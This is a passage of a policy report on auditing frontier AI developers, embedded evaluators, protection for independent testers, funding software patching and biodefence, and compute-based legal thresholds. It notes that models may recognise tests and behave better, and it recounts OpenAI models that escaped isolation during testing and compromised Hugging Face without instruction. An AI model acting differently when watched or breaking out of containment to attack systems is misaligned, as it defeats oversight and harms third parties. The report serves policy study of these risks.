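2. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model.
3. A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual.

Apollo makes its money from evaluation and would benefit if companies accepted this argument. But the argument's first two points concern facts that nobody can learn by questioning the finished model.

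#### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues use the term "frontier AI auditing" for work that goes beyond testing. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. They would look at the whole company, including its computer security, internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety.

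The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they justify. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. For the leading developers, it recommends moving soon to AAL-2, where auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

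These levels would help people interpret an audit correctly. A company could receive a clean report at AAL-1 while hiding a serious problem, and an honest summary would have to make that clear. The paper also proposes that each finding expire when its assumptions no longer hold, for instance after the developer retrains the model. That makes auditing a continuing expense, so a one-off grant is a poor way to fund it.

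#### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access much like an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, set out what this should involve in an open letter with more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

- Evaluators control what they write, no frontier company owns or governs them, and they have no other significant business with the company. Their pay doesn't depend on their findings.
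- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators can report directly to the company's board and publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company can ask only for temporary redactions, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy or trade secrets.
- The company can't retaliate with lawsuits, and evaluators can count on funding even after an unflattering report.
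- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, apart from customers' sensitive data.

Many of the signatories work for organisations that would do the evaluating, so they are partly asking for better terms for themselves. Most of the conditions would be reasonable whoever asked for them, but the second raises developers' costs and increases the number of people who might leak their secrets.

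Two companies have since published very different arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

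OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire, giving each access suited to its task. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the work but argues that the evaluators get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

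Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how an evaluator can keep some independence under restrictions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

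Goodfire's work is harder to call independent. Its staff will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The project may well make the models safer, but a company with these ties to OpenAI should not be the only judge of their safety.

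Deeper access also makes evaluators a target for spies and thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds a developer's unreleased models or training records would need much stronger protection, and whoever pays for the evaluation should also pay for that protection.

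Even good access achieves little if the company can ignore the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. Under the White House accord, a board committee should make sure the company fixes the problems found. The committee would be easier to hold to this if it had to publish its reasons for rejecting an evaluator's advice.

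#### The EU's rule on outside evaluators

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

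That second exception makes funding more important. If Europe has too few evaluators, a developer can truthfully report that none was available. A pooled fund or grant programme that trained more evaluators would make the exception harder to use. But under the code the developer still chooses and pays the evaluator, so the conflict of interest largely remains.

### Legal protection for people who test without permission

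Some of the most useful testers have no agreement with the developer. Testing a closed model's safeguards means trying to get past them, which the terms of service usually forbid. The developer can close the testers' accounts and might sue them for breaking the terms or under anti-hacking laws. Even a weak legal threat may deter a graduate student from testing.

In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. It also concerns security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests whether a model gives dangerous medical advice.

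Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, rules that protect testers who follow agreed good practice. A tester might have to use only their own accounts, stay away from other people's data, and warn the developer before publishing a dangerous weakness. In return, the developer would agree not to sue or ban them. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a liability gap, so a tester who carelessly damaged somebody's system would still be liable.

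Signatories to the EU code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test released models, but only if the evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing confidential user data and following the developer's disclosure policy.

A developer can reasonably object that it can't tell a researcher from an attacker, because both send the same requests. It would help if researchers registered their project with an independent body, such as the proposed clearinghouse, and used an account that the developer recognises and promises not to close. But the developer would then know it was being tested and might treat the account differently, so researchers would need to repeat some tests from ordinary accounts under the same legal protection.

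### How this changes for open-weight models

After an open-weight model's release, outsiders can test it without anyone's permission and publish the results. The weights give them deeper access to the model than most evaluators get to a closed one, but don't show them the company's training records or its staff's decisions.

Studying Kimi K3 for about 60 days would take 50,000 chip-hours, which would cost only $150,000 at $3 an hour. Staff would probably cost more. No developer is required to pay for such a study, and a Chinese company is unlikely to join an American fund voluntarily. Grants and philanthropy are therefore the natural sources of money. Their main weakness is that they don't give evaluators access to the model, but this doesn't matter once the weights are public.

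A pooled fund could also pay for tests of open-weight models from companies that don't contribute, but this would create a different conflict of interest. Closed-model developers would be funding tests of their cheaper competitors and might welcome alarming results, which would give the evaluator a reason to be too harsh instead of too lenient. Assigning evaluators independently and rechecking a random sample of their results would guard against both biases.

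Testing before release still requires the developer's cooperation. Several signatories of the White House accord, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, have published open weights, so their auditors could examine future open models before release. The Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models have not signed the accord.

A funder could offer any open-weight developer a free test before release. Ten tests a year, at $500,000 each, would add about a tenth to the cost of the levy. Developers might accept if the result helped them win customers. Public bodies could strengthen that incentive by requiring audits when they buy AI systems for uses such as health and defence, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. A hospital group could then require an independent report on the exact version of the model it planned to run, whether or not the weights were public.

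## Funding defensive tools and early access for defenders

Testing a model doesn't stop other developers from building an equally capable one. If a dangerous ability is going to spread, governments can use the time before it does to make attacks fail. In cybersecurity, that time depends on the lag of several months between closed and open-weight models.

OpenAI calls this period the defender's window. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* credits defenders with two advantages while it lasts. They can give AI agents direct access to their own source code, and they can use frontier models while attackers rely on widely available ones. To benefit fully, defenders have to complete four steps before the window closes:

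time to find a flaw + check it + repair it + install the repair < lag

AI has greatly sped up the first step. On CyberGym, an academic test of how well models find software flaws, scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). People still do much of the work in the other three steps.

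### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a prize competition from 2023 to 2025 for systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse) without human help. ARPA-H, a similar agency for health research, helped fund it. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, so they knew what the systems should find. Repairing a flaw earned more points than finding one, but only if the program still worked afterwards.

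The prizes totaled $29.5 million. Seven small companies received $1 million each to take part, seven semi-finalists won $2 million each in August 2024, and the top three teams shared $8.5 million a year later. Paying in stages helped because a small team can't work for two years with only the chance of a prize at the end.

| Round | Planted flaws found | Planted flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-final, August 2024 | 37% | 25% |
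| Final, August 2025 | 77% (54 of 70) | 61% (43 of 70) |

In the final, the systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, and produced repairs for 11 of them. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, not counting the teams' work to build the systems. The finalists had to publish their systems as open source, which gave the public reusable tools for its money but also lets attackers use the parts that find flaws.

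The competition showed that software can write working repairs cheaply. A system scored points as soon as its repair passed the organisers' tests, but in a real project a maintainer (one of the people who look after the code) has to understand the change, accept it and support it for years.

### The clearinghouse and the search for grants

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to join. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates scanning for flaws, confirms which are real, decides which to repair first and helps distribute the patches. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle, Hale reported in July (*White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026).

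If three AI companies scan the same program, its maintainers may receive three reports of the same flaw, each describing it differently. A clearinghouse could save a lot of work by merging the reports before anyone contacts the maintainers.

The clearinghouse's funding is unclear. The order relies on existing appropriations, and the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report also warns that collecting sensitive details about models and threats in federal systems could attract attackers. A central list of unrepaired flaws would be especially valuable to them, so part of any budget has to go toward protecting it.

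The same section directed the White House budget office to find out whether any federal grant programme had money for applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". This instruction adds no new money and covers finding flaws but not repairing them.

The order also told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. A hospital with no security engineer would also need someone to use the model and install the fixes.

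### Project Glasswing and OpenAI's programmes

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The company gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 50 partners so that they could scan their own software, rather than releasing it to everyone (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). It added more organisations in June. In October it merged Glasswing with another programme and divided access into three tiers, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

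Some partners fixed far more flaws than usual. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times the normal number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic was describing the success of its own product, but its examples fit a wider rise in patching. According to Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026), Microsoft's November update fixed 1,252 flaws. For each one, security teams at Microsoft's customers had to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk that the patch would break other software.

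OpenAI chose broader access. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says many defenders should get advanced models, with more powerful access for those who have earned more trust. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's tighter control. By August, OpenAI was supplying its cyber models to security companies for use in their own products and services (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). A more specialised model followed on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents it as able to find flaws and develop fixes while staying within the limits a researcher sets.

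OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders with few resources, starting in the US and giving priority to essential services such as water and electricity. It hopes they will use it all within six months. The subsidy is far larger than DARPA's prizes, but it pays for the use of OpenAI's product, so a water company can't spend it on an engineer.

### Who gets early access, and who waits

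Giving selected defenders access to a closed model before its public release gives them extra time. If they get it two months early, and an open-weight model matches it five months after the public release, they have seven months to prepare and other organisations have five.

Organisations left out of early access may also become easier targets. Attackers can compare the code before and after a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. A large company that patches quickly is protected from that flaw, but a small one that runs the same software and patches slowly is more exposed than before. Security companies without early access may also lose customers to competitors that have it.

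Keeping the early-access group small at first reduces the risk that an attacker steals a partner's account or that a partner misuses the model. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models out of general release in the spring because safeguards had not kept up with the models' abilities.

Executive Order 14409 lets developers and US officials jointly select "trusted partners" for early access to the most capable cyber models, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that there are no public criteria for selection. Organisations therefore can't tell whether they qualify, and those that officials reject have no basis for an appeal.

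The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria for early access based on what an organisation does. A small team that maintains encryption software used by thousands of companies might then rank above a large retailer. Such criteria would also make it harder to favour companies with good political connections. They should also cover the ability to repair flaws, since early access does little for a partner that can only find them.

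OpenAI's April plan would reach smaller infrastructure providers through intermediaries, according to TechInformed. OpenAI wouldn't have to check thousands of small utilities itself, but each intermediary would have to supervise how its customers use a powerful model. A town whose supplier isn't in the programme would still have to wait for access.

A fixed timetable for widening access would limit the damage from poor choices about who gets it early. Maintainers of the most widely used software could get access first, followed by hospitals and utilities with their suppliers, and then any organisation that passes an identity check. This last group should get access well before open-weight models are expected to match the model's capabilities. The developer can also end access for a partner that misuses the model.

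### What OpenAI wants governments to do

OpenAI published a blueprint for cyber defence on 21 October 2026, after its own models had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the company was testing the models with reduced safeguards when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, presents the incident as a preview of what typical attackers will be able to do within months.

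OpenAI wants governments to:

- Require model developers, the companies that host models, the businesses that offer them to customers, and users to secure the systems they control.
- Help organisations modernise their defences and put advanced AI in defenders' hands.
- Strengthen public institutions and encourage investment in security, including long-neglected work such as maintaining software and recovering from attacks.

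The first request would cover companies that host open-weight models such as Kimi K3, even if the developer is beyond a government's reach, but it wouldn't stop attackers who run the model themselves.

OpenAI sells the kind of access it wants governments to encourage, so officials should compare its offer with other ways to spend the money. But duties to secure one's own systems would also apply to OpenAI, and the Hugging Face incident strongly supports them.

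### Repairs are falling behind discoveries

Glasswing provides the best public figures on the four steps, because Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
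| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

More than half of the reports, 3,225, went to maintainers without the outside check.

The security company VulnCheck counted fewer repairs than Anthropic did, using the public ledger in which Anthropic lists each finding it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 entries marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 were with maintainers and not marked as fixed. By these figures, maintainers had repaired about 4% of the reported flaws, compared with 12% by Anthropic's figures.

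VulnCheck's figure is probably too low. In September, the same reviewer had found 202 repairs in the ledger, when Anthropic's total was 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By November, the ledger had gained 15 repairs and Anthropic's total had risen by 208. Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw until its disclosure window closes, so recent repairs may take time to appear in the ledger. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

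Even Anthropic's more favourable figures show a growing backlog. Openwall (2026) preserved Anthropic's totals for 22 May, when maintainers had received 1,596 reports and repaired 97 flaws. By 2 November, the number of reports without a repair had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers fixed roughly 100 flaws a month over that period, and at that rate they would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, while the lag they are working against is a matter of months.

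#### How many of the reports matter

Some of those reports don't require a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, the project rejected 19 of the 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had not yet assessed the other nine.

That result doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. The percentage counts findings that outside security firms confirmed, including flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't consider worth fixing. A report can therefore count toward the 94.2% and still waste a maintainer's time. According to Garrity, Claude also rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings.

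VulnCheck less convincingly treats 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match with another of the company's own findings, so most of the duplicates reflect poor sorting. The concern about delay is still fair, because Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

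VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers use, so it benefits when customers worry about which ones to prioritize. Still, the figure supports ranking flaws carefully before spending money on all of them.

#### Finding flaws or fixing them

Extra money for finding flaws currently adds to a backlog that maintainers can't clear. Anthropic describes human checking as its bottleneck, and its new free scanner lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This speeds up reporting but shifts the checking to maintainers, who were already short of time. eWeek reported that some had asked Anthropic months earlier to slow down.

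Clearing the queue might cost roughly $19 million. This assumes that an engineer needs one week for each of the 4,460 reports, including those that turn out to be wrong. At 46 working weeks a year, that is 97 person-years, at $200,000 each. eWeek reported in May that a serious flaw takes about two weeks to fix on average. If all of that were working time, the cost would double to about $39 million, still under 4% of OpenAI's $1 billion subsidy.

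Money for new engineers wouldn't buy immediate repairs, because they need time to learn an unfamiliar program. Searching for flaws also remains worthwhile, since attackers may find one that defenders have missed. But a funder could require every automated report to include a proposed repair and a test that demonstrates the flaw, and could pay maintainers to review both.

### Paying people to maintain shared software

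Between 70% and 90% of modern software comes from open-source components, according to Real Instituto Elcano's *Can open source secure Europe’s digital infrastructure?*. Companies can use these components for free, and many contribute nothing to their upkeep. Jack Cable, who worked on open-source security at CISA, told CyberScoop that everyone was now facing the consequences of years of underinvestment.

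The programming language PHP shows both the benefits and the limits of steady funding. About 70% of websites whose server language is known run on it. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws that could let attackers run their own code on a server. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, uses the episode to argue that companies should give open-source projects both money and staff.

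Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that funds open-source software, had already given the project €205,000 in 2023 and 2024. Follow-up work on a 2024 security audit funded by the agency found early signs of the problem behind one of the flaws, according to *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) by OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security. OpenSSF says a safe fix then required deep expertise and difficult choices about compatibility. The PHP Foundation was paying engineers who could do this, but it acknowledged that it had been short of resources and had made some poor decisions.

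Because an audit alone would have left the flaw in place, OpenSSF recommends funding both the search for flaws and the expertise, testing and maintenance needed to repair them. It also stresses that a repair protects nobody until hosting companies, public bodies and other users install it. Governments can help directly by updating their own systems quickly and requiring their suppliers to do the same.

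The sums are small. According to Reinvantage, Germany's fund has given more than €24 million to around 60 projects, including curl and PHP, and its annual budget reached €17 million in 2025. That averages about €400,000 per project, enough for a few engineers for a year. In the US, Alpha-Omega, which manages grants for open-source security, gave the PHP Foundation money for a new security team, as The PHP Foundation (2026) announced in May.

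A permanent team costs more than a one-off audit, but its members already know the code when a serious flaw turns up. Public funders could start with the few hundred components that most other software depends on and commit money for several years, so that maintainers can leave their other jobs.

### Do open weights help defenders?

Hugging Face's experience is the best recent example for those who say defenders need open-weight models. The company had difficulty using closed American models to investigate a break-in. An investigator has to show a model the attacker's commands and malicious code, and a filter designed to stop attacks may block that material. An open-weight model run on the company's own machines has no such filter, and the evidence stays on those machines.

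Vetted access can solve part of this problem. An approved investigator gets a closed model with fewer restrictions, but a company that discovers an attack at night can't wait days for approval. It might also be in a country the supplier doesn't serve. The signatories of the July open letter had this dependence on suppliers in mind when they argued that defenders need strong open models of their own.

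Attackers value the same features, and OpenAI warns that they are using increasingly capable open-weight models to speed up their attacks. OpenAI sells access to closed models and gains if customers fear open ones, but the warning is credible because government testers found weak safeguards in Kimi K3.

This evidence doesn't settle the matter for either side. Keeping a model closed may not keep every attacker out, because criminals could steal or resell customers' accounts. Many attackers also don't need the best model. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told Help Net Security that even mid-tier systems can give them a meaningful advantage.

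Whether attackers or defenders gain more from an open model depends largely on how fast the defender can act. A software company that controls its code and updates it every day can use the model to find and fix a flaw the same day. A hospital may depend on a scanner that the manufacturer no longer updates, so it can use the same model to find a flaw and still be unable to fix it. An attacker needs only one way in and doesn't have to worry about breaking anything.

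Open weights therefore probably help well-staffed defenders and hurt slow ones, at least until the slow ones get help with repairs. Once a strong model is public, governments have little reason to discourage defenders from using it, because attackers already have it. The developer of a new model that is much better at attacks could first offer it to maintainers as a hosted service and publish the weights some months later. That would give maintainers early access like Glasswing's, but the developer would lose some of the early attention that a free release brings.

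### Biological defences take longer

A software company can copy a finished patch to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to go through design, trials, manufacturing and delivery, and then be injected into each person. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first large Western countries authorised a vaccine in December. That was very fast for a vaccine, but still longer than open-weight models usually lag behind closed ones, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer.

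Governments therefore have to pay for defences before a closed model shows a dangerous biological ability, often without knowing which disease they will face.

| Defence | What it does | Main delay | Recent US public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Stops suspicious orders for genetic material | Getting every supplier to take part | Little, because suppliers bear most of the cost |
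| Early detection | Looks for new diseases in sewage, travellers and patients | Building a wide enough network | $52 million requested for a new detection system in fiscal 2026 |
| Vaccines, drugs and stockpiles | Protect or treat people | Development, trials and manufacturing | About $2.8 billion in fiscal 2024 |

#### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Screening software compares each order with the sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order, and the supplier refuses it if they don't.

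Screening doesn't depend on which AI model the customer used. Someone who gets instructions from an open-weight model with its safeguards removed still needs the physical material, so screening is one of the few safeguards that work after a model's weights are public.

But screening coverage is incomplete. Members of the main industry group screen voluntarily and are usually credited with about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, so a determined buyer can look for a supplier outside the group. Small laboratory machines that print DNA could also let users avoid suppliers. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. A May 2025 presidential order called for a revised policy within 90 days, but officials missed that deadline.

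AI can also help people disguise an order for dangerous DNA. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to generate tens of thousands of variants of 72 dangerous proteins. Screening tools missed many of them. After suppliers updated their software, the tools caught about 97% of the variants most likely to still work. The repair took months rather than years, which shows that screening is the part of biological defence most like cybersecurity. Screening also needs continued funding, because each better design tool may require another update.

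#### Detection and treatment

Early detection gives doctors and vaccine makers more time to respond. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage or in samples from air travellers and look for an unfamiliar virus that is becoming more common. They don't have to know in advance which virus to look for, so they could detect one that someone has newly designed. A small monitoring network may detect a virus only after it has spread widely, but a larger one costs money every year even if there is no outbreak.

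Treatment gets most of the money. In fiscal 2024, Congress provided about $1 billion for BARDA, the federal agency that supports the development of vaccines and drugs for emergencies. It also provided $825 million to buy new ones and $980 million for the national stockpile. Research funding can be unstable. In August 2025, the government began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, although mRNA was the technology behind some of the fastest-developed Covid-19 vaccines.

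Masks, better ventilation and air filters don't need to match a particular disease, so governments can buy them before an attack and use them on the first day. They reduce infections without ending an outbreak, but they would protect hospital and utility workers during the months before a vaccine is ready.

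## What a legal threshold measures: computing power, capability or the developer

Paying for defences does not restrict what developers can release. A law that requires developers to test a model, protect it or report accidents needs a threshold, a rule for deciding which duties apply to which models or companies.

The rule has to be cheap to apply because every model must be checked against it. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and testing each of them at $500,000 would cost more than $1 trillion. Lawmakers therefore look for something developers already know, such as how much computing power they used, and reserve expensive tests for the few models above the threshold. Any such rule will burden the developers of some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

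### Counting the operations

Most of the laws passed so far base their thresholds on training compute. A developer can estimate this as 6 × parameters × training tokens, the same rule of thumb that gives Apertus's total.

For each token of training text, the model multiplies a number by each of its parameters and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, so it slightly underestimates the total.

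Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is almost four times the EU's line of 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later, has 671 billion parameters but sends each token through only a small part of the network. Only the 37 billion parameters that are active for a given token count:

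6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek-V3 therefore used a third of the EU's limit and less than a tenth of Llama's total, yet it matched or beat Llama on most of the standard tests that DeepSeek reported. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵, well above the limit.

A regulator can check these totals against the chip-hours a developer used. Meta reported about 30.8 million for Llama, and DeepSeek about 2.8 million for DeepSeek-V3. If each chip does 300 to 400 trillion useful operations a second, Llama took 3.3 to 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations and DeepSeek-V3 took 3.0 to 4.0 × 10²⁴. Both ranges include the formula's answer.

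*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a first filter largely for these practical reasons. A developer knows before training starts how much compute it will use, outsiders can verify the amount, and a company can't easily stay under the threshold without giving up some capability. Crossing it by accident is also very unlikely. At the same chip speeds, 10²⁶ operations would take 69 to 93 million chip-hours and cost $210–280 million at $3 an hour, far more than university groups and most start-ups can afford.

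### What training compute leaves out

The count measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. Switzerland's Apertus took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V3, but is the weaker model. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, gives many similar examples. In one, Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023, was outperformed a year later by Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B, which by the formula had used about a fifth of the compute. Hooker concludes that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold to work as a safety rule.

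Three techniques weaken the link further.

**Distillation** lets a developer copy ability from a stronger model with very little compute. By the formula, training a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a five-millionth of the EU's threshold. Under the AI Act's recitals, compute used to generate synthetic training data also counts towards the total. But if a company only bought the answers, the far larger amount of compute used to train the model that wrote them counts towards another developer's total.

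**Reinforcement learning** can make a model much more capable while adding little to its compute count. DeepSeek used it to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. R1 scored 80% on a difficult mathematics competition for school students, compared with 39% for V3. DeepSeek later reported that this work took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of what V3 had needed. Developers have since used much more computing power for this stage, so it now adds more to the count.

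A threshold based on training compute doesn't count computing at the time of use. If a model solves a hacking task in 20% of its attempts and the user can see when it has worked, five independent attempts succeed 67% of the time. A user who can pay for more attempts therefore gets a more capable attacker, even though the weights and the training total are the same.

Developers could also avoid a known threshold by stopping just below it. For these reasons, De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". Heim and Koessler similarly recommend using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, but not which safeguards a model needs. Hooker's evidence is strong against a law that relies on compute alone, but weaker against one that uses it only as a first check. Even as a first check, a compute threshold fails if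 it misses another model like DeepSeek-V3.

A lower computing threshold for particular kinds of model can help. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The second threshold was a thousand times lower because a small specialised model might do serious harm.

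### Laws and bills that use the count

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
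| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶, with a revenue test for large developers | Similar to California's, but incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ and more than $50 million in revenue, with more duties above $500 million | Similar to California's, plus a licensed outside verifier every six months | Discussion draft, stalled |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶, with tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Reports for all, audits for large developers, continuous outside assessment for the largest | Introduced in July 2026, not passed |

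The EU's rule is the most flexible. A developer that crosses 10²⁵ must notify the Commission, but may argue that its model doesn't pose the serious risks the law is meant to address. The Commission can also designate a model below the line because of its capabilities, as it could have done with a model like DeepSeek-V3. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) points out that California and New York have no such power. A model at 9 × 10²⁵ therefore escapes their rules however dangerous it is.

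The American threshold of 10²⁶ covers far fewer models than a threshold of 10²⁵. Sexton cites Epoch AI counts of at least 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025 and only a handful above 10²⁶.

The American laws don't require developers to get anyone's permission. Developers mostly have to write things down, publish them and tell the government when something goes wrong. The laws are so similar that a company that complies with one has already done much of what the others require, though deadlines and penalties differ. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while New York can charge up to $3 million for a repeat violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, which adds compulsory outside audits. In September 2026, California also set up systems for certifying independent evaluators and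 registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

#### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act and has the same lead sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It uses compute to decide whether a developer is covered at all and money to decide how much it must do. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, with revenue and spending measured over the previous 36 months:

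- Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents, such as stolen weights or a loss of control.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending must also publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo an audit every year.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending must also keep a licensed outside verifier, who can see its unredacted records at any time.

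Fines can reach $1 million per violation per day, so a company that ignored one duty for a month could owe about $30 million.

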